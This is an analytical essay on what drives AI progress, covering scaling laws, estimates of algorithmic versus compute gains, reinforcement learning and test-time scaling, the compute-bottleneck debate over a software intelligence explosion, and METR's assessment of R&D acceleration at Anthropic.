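To build GPT-3, OpenAI kept GPT-2's basic design and made it over a hundred times larger. GPT-3 was more than ten times as large as any earlier neural network. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen admitted that he was among the many people surprised that such an increase in size still improved performance.

Later models fit the same pattern. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributes 80–90% of the differences in performance among the leading models to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold at the frontier. No laboratory overtook the leaders by using much better algorithms on old hardware. The small models that now run on gaming computers came after the large ones.

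Scaling laws help explain why progress followed spending. A company that can predict the loss of an expensive training run from cheaper ones has a good reason to pay for it, and so do its rivals. Christiano expected something close to this in a field where a lot of money is at stake.

The comparison of 809 models can't fully separate compute from ideas, because companies that buy the most chips can also hire the most researchers. The lack of a sudden leap also doesn't show that no such leap was possible. But if a small team could easily have built a far better AI on the hardware of 2010 or 2015, it is surprising that nobody did, given how many people were trying and how much it would have been worth.

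### The case that ideas still mattered

A scaling law describes one method. Kaplan and colleagues' main results are for transformers, so nobody could have measured those curves before the transformer was introduced in 2017. A better design can lower the curve or make it steeper, but the old curve can't be used to predict this.

A more recent example is reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which trains language models by trial and error. DeepSeek used it on R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, and reported that the model's score on a hard American maths competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took only 3.75% as much compute as the original training. Adding the same proportion of compute to the ordinary training of a model like Chinchilla would lower its loss by about 0.001.

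This is good evidence that a change of method can bring large gains on existing machines. But reinforcement learning is decades old, and it works here only if the model can already solve the problems some of the time, which earlier and smaller models rarely did. Developers then used far more compute for reinforcement learning, and OpenAI increased the amount more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3.

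Khatri and colleagues also found that compute can't always make up for a worse method. They describe the share of problems a model solves after training with compute *C* as

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*).

Here *R*₀ is the starting share, and *A* is a ceiling that the model approaches but never passes. *C*_mid is the compute that brings half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, ten times *C*_mid brings 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times brings 99%, so compute beyond that adds little unless the ceiling rises.

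Different methods had different ceilings. Calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, so according to the fitted curve, the old version would not have passed 52% even with unlimited compute. But this fix is hardly a deep insight into thinking. The final recipe combined many existing techniques, which fits Hanson's picture of small improvements better than Yudkowsky's. Larger models also had higher ceilings, so spending more on a bigger model could achieve some of what a better method did.

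### Reinforcement learning and longer answers up to late 2026

The results of reinforcement learning are still harder to predict than those of ordinary training. Khatri and colleagues used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run to predict its result at 100,000 very closely, but that is only a doubling of compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) made accurate predictions across a hundredfold increase, though for programs learning two video games. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the reliability of such forecasts for language models depended on the training problems and the subject tested.

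Cheng and colleagues also asked whether this training teaches models new ways to reason or helps them choose better among the ways they already have. If it only improves the choice, the underlying ability came from the earlier, much larger training run. They let models try each problem up to 1,024 times. After training on maths, models usually solved more problems on the first try than before, but often fewer within 1,024 tries. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, one model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 tries.

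They then compared the strategies in the answers. About 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in 16 answers from the original model. Some of those strategies may have been rare rather than new. A strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 answers 44% of the time.

Developers can also use more compute while a model is answering. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between extending one line of reasoning, comparing many finished answers, and searching through unfinished ones. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent tries. Repeated attempts are useful only if something can pick out the correct answer, such as a program that checks proofs.

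A smaller model can sometimes beat a larger one if it uses more compute when answering. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites such results on difficult reasoning tasks but notes that the gains depend on the task and the search method. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts with the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) considers training and inference compute together and finds that the best use of compute is to train a model on more text than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends.

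Longer answers make hardware overhangs harder to estimate. When developers learned to use reasoning time well, chips that companies already owned became more valuable. But if an AI has to write 100 times as much for each answer to match a human expert, the same chips can do the work of only a hundredth as many experts.

### Smooth loss and abrupt abilities

A steady fall in loss doesn't guarantee that abilities will improve steadily. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that many abilities appeared sharply once language models passed a certain size. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied the next year that the jumps often came from how researchers scored the tests.

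Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets no credit unless every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, it succeeds on about 0.1% of problems. At 90% accuracy per digit, it succeeds on about 35% of problems, and at 99% accuracy, it succeeds on about 90%. Gradual improvement on individual digits therefore produces a steep rise in the score.

The way abilities are scored doesn't explain every sudden gain. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who found that models begin to show some abilities only when their loss falls below a threshold, even on measures that change gradually. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supports the theory that a model learns individual skills abruptly, but learns so many of them at different times that its total loss falls smoothly. Larger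 models learn these skills faster on average.

Yudkowsky was right that a smooth graph can hide a sudden change. But his argument requires a sudden change in something as broad as the ability to do AI research. If that ability depends on hundreds of separate skills, it should improve fairly gradually even if a model learns each one suddenly. It could still jump if one missing skill was holding back all the others.

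### How the participants took it

In 2021, Christiano said he didn't think GPT-3 was missing a "core of generality", and expected its successors to improve gracefully up to human level. Yudkowsky suspected that making models larger had already stopped helping much. His evidence was a report that GPT-4 would not be much larger than GPT-3, although OpenAI could easily have afforded 1.75 trillion parameters. When someone pointed out that GPT-4 would still use much more compute, Yudkowsky answered that a way to use that compute without a larger model would be "unnerving".

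Hoffmann and colleagues published such a method four months later. If the unofficial estimate is right, GPT-4 also had about 1.8 trillion parameters, so the report had misled him. In 2023, Yudkowsky said GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected this technology to become. He had expected several separate discoveries like the transformer, the last of which would produce something more clearly intelligent than a model only "on the threshold". GPT-4 therefore counts against his view of what scaling could do, but he never thought scaling was irrelevant. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* reports him saying that a future GPT "plus 'a few other things'" could threaten human existence.

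Hanson still thinks a sudden takeover is unlikely. Steady gains from larger models gave him little reason to change his mind, because his doubts were about one AI pulling far ahead of the others.

Sutton isn't sure that language models are an example of his own lesson. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, published in September 2025, he said that they clearly use massive computation but also contain a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to replace language models, which would be another case of methods based on human knowledge losing to more general ones. Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience, as they had done to win gold at the Math Olympiad. Sutton replied that maths is different because a machine can work out the consequences without observing the world. He added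 that people who begin with human knowledge tend to get locked into it.

Patel also pointed out that hand-designed methods have lost because computing power grows much faster than the number of researchers. Once AIs can do research, their number could grow as fast as computing power, and designing methods by hand might become worthwhile again. Sutton doubted that the question made sense, because by then somebody would already have solved the main problem. But he called his lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it might not hold for the next 70 years.

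## How much AI progress came from compute and how much from algorithms

A scaling law describes how performance changes with more compute when the method stays fixed. To measure what better methods contributed, researchers instead fix a level of performance, such as a particular test score, and estimate how much less training compute is needed to reach it each year. They then compare this reduction with the growth in the compute that developers used.

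Suppose training a model to reach a certain score took 3 × 10^24 FLOP last year and takes 10^24 this year. Each operation now achieves as much as three operations did last year because algorithms have improved. If the largest training run also grew fivefold, the combined gain is the same as using 15 times the compute with last year's algorithms. Researchers call this a 15-fold increase in effective compute. Because the two gains multiply, researchers usually divide the credit by counting doublings. Threefold is about 1.6 doublings and fivefold is about 2.3, so algorithms get 41% of the credit and compute gets 59%.

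The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives growth of about 5× a year for the compute used in the largest training runs and roughly 2–6× a year for algorithmic efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would account for 30% of the combined growth at 2× and 53% at 6×. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth in compute. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), compute per dollar has risen about 1.5× a year for six decades, so most of the fivefold annual growth must have come from bigger budgets and longer training runs.

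### Grace's six domains and Hanson's explanation

Comparisons of algorithmic and hardware progress predate large language models. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covered logic solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring, mixed integer programming (a kind of planning problem), and some early machine learning. MIRI wanted the data for the argument about returns on cognitive reinvestment. Grace found that gains from algorithms were 50–100% as large as those from hardware, or between a third and a half of the total. Most improvements were small, and overall progress was fairly smooth.

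The six areas aren't a random sample. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, note that Grace considered the estimates optimistic, partly because people notice problems where progress is fast. AI Impacts points out that mixed integer programming, for example, drew attention because it had already improved so much.

Hanson thought it odd that algorithms and hardware had improved at similar rates, because huge companies make chips, while many small groups of programmers improve algorithms by watching and copying one another. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* (2013), he suggested that decent ideas for better algorithms are always plentiful, but that most are hard to explore until computers get faster. He later added that people may already know of better algorithms that don't work on smaller machines. He reasoned that if better algorithms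 depend on faster hardware, algorithms will improve more slowly when chips do, and self-improving software is less likely to make huge gains.

People can now check whether discoveries need large experiments and whether new methods help much on small computers. If discoveries need large experiments, or new methods help much only on large computers, hardware influences when progress happens, as Hanson thought. Yudkowsky's view depends more on how the gains are distributed among discoveries. If one or two discoveries account for most of the gains, he was right that a single insight can produce a very large gain, even if nobody could have made full use of it earlier.

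### Early estimates for neural networks

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 15 months.

The answer depends heavily on the level of performance chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months. For 88%, it halved every 20 days, which would cut it almost 250,000-fold in a year. Only the newest models came close to 88%, so the 20-day figure probably rests on very little data.

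Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, so they did not have to choose a single performance level. In their version, each parameter and each token contributes more to performance every year. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, halving every 14 months would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 380, and halving every 5 months would reduce it by a factor of 17 million. They also estimated that growth in compute contributed more to progress than algorithms did.

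Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identifies a potentially larger problem, which is that developers who choose to train on more data may also have better or worse methods than the rest. In Ho and colleagues' fit, extra data improved a model much less than it does in experiments that keep the method fixed. The fit may therefore have attributed too much of the improvement to algorithmic progress. Whitfill's rough correction makes that progress nine times slower, so the compute needed for a given level of performance would halve every six years instead of every eight months.

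### Newer estimates

More data has not brought the estimates closer together. Anson Ho collected several of them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with central figures for training before fine-tuning ranging from about 3× to 20× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a single scale of ability, gives 6×, 10× or 20× depending on the method. Ho's own best guess is 10×, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×.

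One reason for the spread is that companies often don't publish their training compute, so a few models can dominate the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. This is probably because some companies train more efficiently than others at any given time, since a monthly trend of that size would mean algorithms improved 244-million-fold a year. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, the analysis of 809 models, even within a single company the most efficient models get about 41 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient ones.

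The same analysis found that improvements that spread through the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. The 5,000-fold growth in the compute behind the best models amounts to more than four times as many doublings. Better methods mattered more for weaker models, so companies that are catching up gain a lot from them. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a low score on the same test fell 50-fold.

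In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pools four estimates into a rate of about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. In his model, this rate is the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress without extra chips.

### Gains that grow with scale

Nearly all these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute on a small training run as on a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training old and new designs side by side.

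Researchers started with a small transformer and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. Most of the components had each saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together suggests that a modern transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, the design it replaced, but the measured difference was 7.9 times.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to *C*^−0.067 for LSTMs and *C*^−0.093 for transformers, where *C* is training compute. If both curves continue, each tenfold increase in a transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over an LSTM by about 2.4. Removing four later improvements to the transformer hardly changed its exponent, so those improvements help about equally at any size.

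The table shows what Gundlach and colleagues get when they extend the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× |
| Other improvements they counted | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

Measured in doublings, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the saving in training compute. Adding the better balance between model size and training data that Hoffmann and colleagues discovered brings the share to 88%. On a training run of only 10^16 FLOP, all the algorithmic improvements together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 20, which is a smaller gain than Moore's law brings in ten years.

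This makes any annual rate of algorithmic progress hard to interpret. If everyone had switched to transformers in 2018, discovered nothing afterwards and simply trained larger models, algorithms would seem to improve every year relative to LSTMs, because the switch saves more compute on larger runs, but would show no improvement relative to the 2018 transformer. Gundlach and colleagues calculate the rate for a series of mixture-of-experts models, which are modern transformers that use only part of the network for each token. They find growth of 63% a year relative to LSTMs and zero relative to ordinary transformers.

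The exact savings are much less certain than the general pattern. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the table extrapolates the curve by about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents is wrong by up to 25%, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, and it could fall outside that range if the curves' starting points are also wrong. Few people have tried to train large LSTMs, so better training settings might also narrow the gap.

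Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's advantage at about 77× for the training runs of 2017, far above Christiano's threefold estimate. By Christiano's rule of thumb, a 77× gain equals more than six years of software progress. But Christiano compared the transformer with the best LSTMs, while Gundlach and colleagues compared it with a plain design already available in 2012.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) examines what would have happened if training runs had never grown. It uses an earlier version of the results, in which the total saving was 21,400×. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the saving drops to 155×, and the halving time rises from about 7 months to 13. The transformer still accounts for nearly all of the smaller saving. Mixture of experts may also save more compute at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a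 saving of 2× at every size, but other researchers have estimated 7× at 10^22 FLOP and even 20× at 10^20.

### Better data and distillation

Better training text also saves compute, and most estimates count this as algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effect of better text from that of better algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

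At 10^19 FLOP, training on text from 2025 instead of 2019 cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and using the newer recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Doing both cut it by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 a year, rather than the 44 expected if the two savings multiplied. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, which was already a transformer, so these figures exclude any savings from the change from LSTMs to transformers.

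The results might look different for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can learn from almost anything even slightly useful. Forethought mentions research claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the text at all. Patel and Han also think their experiment undervalues the newer recipes, because many of the changes keep very large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, which doesn't matter much at 10^19 FLOP.

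OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a small model called nanochat, trained for $73, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6× to this almost 600-fold fall in cost, better learning algorithms 5×, code that makes better use of the chips 2.5×, and better data 8×. He chose these guesses to fit the total, but they show how the cost could fall this much without any very large discovery after the transformer.

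Byrnes also suspects that companies count some gains twice. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that connection problems cut the usable share of their speed from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. If the company counts that fix as a 1.5× algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips at 60%, it has counted the same improvement as both software and hardware. Byrnes thinks this may partly explain why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, put algorithmic progress at about 4× a year.

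Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, causes a similar problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities while using only 3% as much training compute. This is a 33-fold improvement only if one ignores the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation is a good way to reproduce existing abilities with less compute, but it can't explain how the larger model acquired them.

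The importance of data supports Hanson's 2008 claim that AI systems were starved for content. Companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data, including text and exercises that experts write for them. This work is mostly many small improvements, as he expected.

### The compute behind each discovery

A method that helps mainly at large scale may still take little compute to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. He estimated how much compute researchers used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

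The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could do that much arithmetic in 11 hours at full speed. Roughly half the innovations needed no more compute than training GPT-2 did, and roughly half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. A quarter required almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, although some needed many chips to test.

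If compute per dollar rises 1.5× a year, the transformer experiments would have cost about 58 times as much in 2007 as in 2017. A large company could have afforded them if anyone there had thought of the design, which counts against the idea that discoveries had to wait for better hardware.

But Barnett counted only the experiments in the first paper about each innovation, leaving out failed attempts, the earlier research it built on, and later tests on larger models. Those later tests can be decisive, because results at small scale don't always hold at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas work well at small scale but not at large scale. A good idea can also show little benefit in small experiments. For example, the old and new rules for balancing model size and training data are about equally efficient near 10^20 FLOP, and the new one is more efficient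 only on larger runs.

The compute used to develop each innovation also grew about 2.5× a year, excluding innovations that needed almost no training. That is much faster than chips got cheaper. If this growth continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP. Researchers may not need that much, since people with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly. Barnett thinks a strict limit on compute might lead them to stop bad experiments earlier and look for methods that suit small systems.

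He concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, whereas Gundlach and colleagues think they might slow it substantially. Both could be right if researchers working under such limits kept finding new methods but gained much less from them.

### Gains that need both

The next table uses Gundlach and colleagues' figures to compare the gains from better methods with the gains from more compute. Each entry gives effective compute as a multiple of that of an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP.

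| | Methods of 2012 | Methods of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 1 | 20 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.3 million | 4.4 billion |

Better methods alone give a 20-fold gain, and more compute alone gives a 1.3-million-fold gain. If the two effects simply multiplied, the combined gain would be 26-million-fold, but developers who had both gained about 170 times that. Measured in doublings, compute alone accounts for 63% of the progress, methods alone account for 14%, and the other 23% required both. Any single figure for the share due to algorithms depends on how that 23% is divided between compute and algorithms, and there is no correct way to divide it.

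For ordinary language-model training, Yudkowsky was right that one idea can be worth far more than hundreds of others. The hardware-limited view better explains the timing, because most of the transformer's value appeared only as training runs grew. Someone who took every 2023 method back to a machine limited to 10^16 FLOP would have gained about a factor of 20, not several thousand. These figures don't cover reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which may also depend on scale.

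*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if developers have enough training compute to use them. In that case, even if AI researchers invented much better algorithms overnight, developers would need more chips to benefit from them. Forethought points out that dependence on scale could also make future progress faster than past progress. If larger computers make new kinds of improvement possible, discoveries at today's scale are a poor guide to what people could find with 100,000 times the compute.

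Byrnes thinks the same history supports a sudden takeoff. He estimates that, apart from the transformer, researchers have improved the core learning algorithm's efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. This suggests to him that researchers quickly get close to the best a new design can do, so a brain-like AI would not need the years of gradual refinement that Greenblatt expects. He admits that one example isn't strong evidence. Even in that example, researchers took until 2022, five years after the transformer appeared, to get the balance between model size and data right.

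## Whether automated AI research is limited by compute

People made nearly all the discoveries behind those estimates. Suppose AI could supply as many researchers as a company wanted, while the company's stock of chips stayed the same. Better algorithms would let the chips run more researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Forecasters call the resulting acceleration a software intelligence explosion. The main objection is that researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a million researchers might spend most of their time waiting for the same chips.

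### How well labour can replace compute

Economists describe this kind of limit with a constant-elasticity production function. Let *K* be the compute available for experiments and *L* the amount of research labour, both set to 1 today. If the two have equal weight, research output is

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits how much the plentiful one can add to output. At exactly 1, the formula becomes *Y* = √(*KL*).

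The next case multiplies labour by 100 and holds compute fixed. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(½ + ½ × 0.01), or 1.98 times today's. At σ = 1, output is √100, or 10 times today's. At σ = 2, ρ is ½ and output is (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30 times today's. The table adds some intermediate values of σ and some larger increases in labour.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
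|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |

If σ is below 1, output has a ceiling that adding researchers cannot raise. But the ceiling makes a big difference only when labour grows far more than 100-fold. With 100 times the labour, output at a σ of 0.83 is still more than half of what it would be at a σ of 1.

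The ceiling also depends on compute's weight. At σ = 0.71, the ceiling is 32 if compute has a quarter of the weight, 5.7 if it has half, and about 2 if it has three quarters.

AI researchers also run on chips, so a company with a fixed stock must divide it between running them and other uses. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats compute for experiments and compute for running AI as separate inputs to research, and training the next model takes a further share. If the two inputs have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, an even split between experiments and AI researchers is best. After that, labour can grow only as fast as better algorithms let the same chips do more cognitive work.

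### When progress would explode

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into a model of algorithmic progress. If *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, then

d*A*/d*t* = θ · *A*^φ · *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ.

*F* is the output of the production function, and θ sets the overall speed. The exponent φ is below 1 if each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate one another's work. Once AI can do everything a human researcher does, *L* grows in proportion to *A*, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AIs.

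If σ is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight of compute. If σ is below 1, the production function has a ceiling, so progress explodes only if φ is greater than 1. If φ were greater than 1, a fixed number of human researchers on a fixed number of computers would already have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

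φ and λ can be combined into *r* = λ/(1 − φ), the number of times efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* at 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If labour were the only input that mattered, any value above 1 would be enough for an explosion. At an elasticity of 1, *r* has to be multiplied by labour's weight before it is compared with 1. Greenblatt's formula gives labour a weight of 0.55, which lowers the range to 0.66 to 1.05.

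The Epoch AI essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of about two thirds. This cuts the returns to labour about threefold, to below 1, so even an elasticity of 1 probably wouldn't allow an explosion. But the calculation counts only how many AIs a company can run. The returns are higher if better algorithms also make each AI a better researcher.

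A ceiling on research effort wouldn't stop progress immediately. If effort jumped to *M* times today's level and stayed there, progress would speed up, then slow as ideas got harder to find. It would return to today's pace once efficiency had grown by a factor of *M*^*r*. That factor is between 8 and 27 if the ceiling is 5.7 times today's effort, and between 64 and about 720 if it is 32 times.

### Two answers from the same data

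Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between people and research compute from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. As compute got cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and replaced compute with the number of such experiments a company could run. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

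A made-up example reproduces the conflict. Suppose wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and a company responds by buying 100 times as much per researcher. The tenfold change in relative prices has produced a hundredfold change in the ratio of compute to researchers, so the elasticity is 2. Now suppose the largest training run also needs 100 times as much compute. Each large experiment then costs ten times more, yet the company still runs the same number per researcher, so by this measure the elasticity is zero.

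The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how companies divided compute between research and training, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, which makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Once their regression controls for training compute, the only remaining variation to explain is in how many people each company employed.

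The first estimate is shaky too, because it drops from 2.58 to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe this result as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies a ceiling on research output. With equal weights, 0.89 would put that ceiling at about 325 times today's level.

### The argument over manufacturing

Before these estimates existed, authors at Epoch AI used a figure from US manufacturing, where a study had put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. They argued that with a value this low, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson quotes them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and isn't sure how they got the tenfold limit. The calculation above may explain it, since with a ceiling of 5.7 and an *r* of 1.2, progress returns to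 today's pace after an eightfold gain.

Davidson thinks manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. Economists usually estimate elasticities of substitution between labour and capital where the ratio of the two varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The estimates cover hiring more workers, but not workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. They also tend to rise over longer periods, because companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory might take decades to reorganise around abundant labour, but fast-thinking AIs might reorganise a research programme in days or weeks.

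He also thinks the ceilings are too low. An elasticity of 0.5 implies that trillions of superintelligent researchers could only double today's rate of progress, and he finds any limit below ten times implausible. He mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster. This is a reasonable objection to very low elasticities, though the researchers were guessing about a kind of company they had never seen.

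Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion but could end it later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He and the Epoch AI researchers may therefore disagree more about how soon the compute limit would matter than about the final outcome.

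### Getting more from the same experiments

Davidson expects AI researchers to need less compute for each discovery, for example by running smaller experiments. If a result at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the result at full scale, a company can run a thousand small experiments with the compute needed for one full-scale experiment. Barnett found that many past innovations began in small experiments, though researchers still had to check later that they worked in large models.

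Choosing experiments better would also help. Suppose one idea in 20 works and testing each takes a full run. If AIs can recognise half the bad ideas without testing them, each success takes an average of 10.5 runs instead of 20. If they also stop the remaining failures a fifth of the way through, each success takes the equivalent of 2.9 full runs, so the same chips produce almost seven times as many discoveries. With perfect judgment, each success would take one run, and the same chips would produce 20 times as many. More thinking couldn't save any compute beyond that, which is the kind of ceiling the sceptics have in mind.

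More efficient algorithms also relax the compute limit. If an improvement halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Davidson argues that this undermines the whole objection, because the number of possible experiments grows along with the number of researchers. But the same improvement also makes the model produced by the largest training run more capable. If researchers have to experiment near the size of the newest models, they can run no more experiments than before.

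Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's total AI compute over the past decade. The world can therefore run fewer experiments near the size of the largest training runs than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero, at which nothing could have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7 or 0.8, because the number of researchers grew a great deal in the same period.

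He adds that researchers don't need every approach to escape the compute limit. They could also improve the software that surrounds a model or have models generate better training data. If one of these approaches makes good use of abundant labour and little compute, companies will move their efforts there. Greenblatt's comparison of slow and automated companies made him similarly optimistic about research on a fixed stock of chips.

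The Epoch AI essay proposes experiments to test whether compute limits AI research, including giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and separating the contribution of better data from that of better algorithms. A company could run the compute budget experiment with its own staff, though it would have to give some teams less compute than they want.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

By late 2026, AI was doing enough research for outsiders to look for its effects. From 12 August to 29 October, the evaluation group METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic, who interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic could remove confidential information before publication. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)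 that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests, or because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress.

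Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work.

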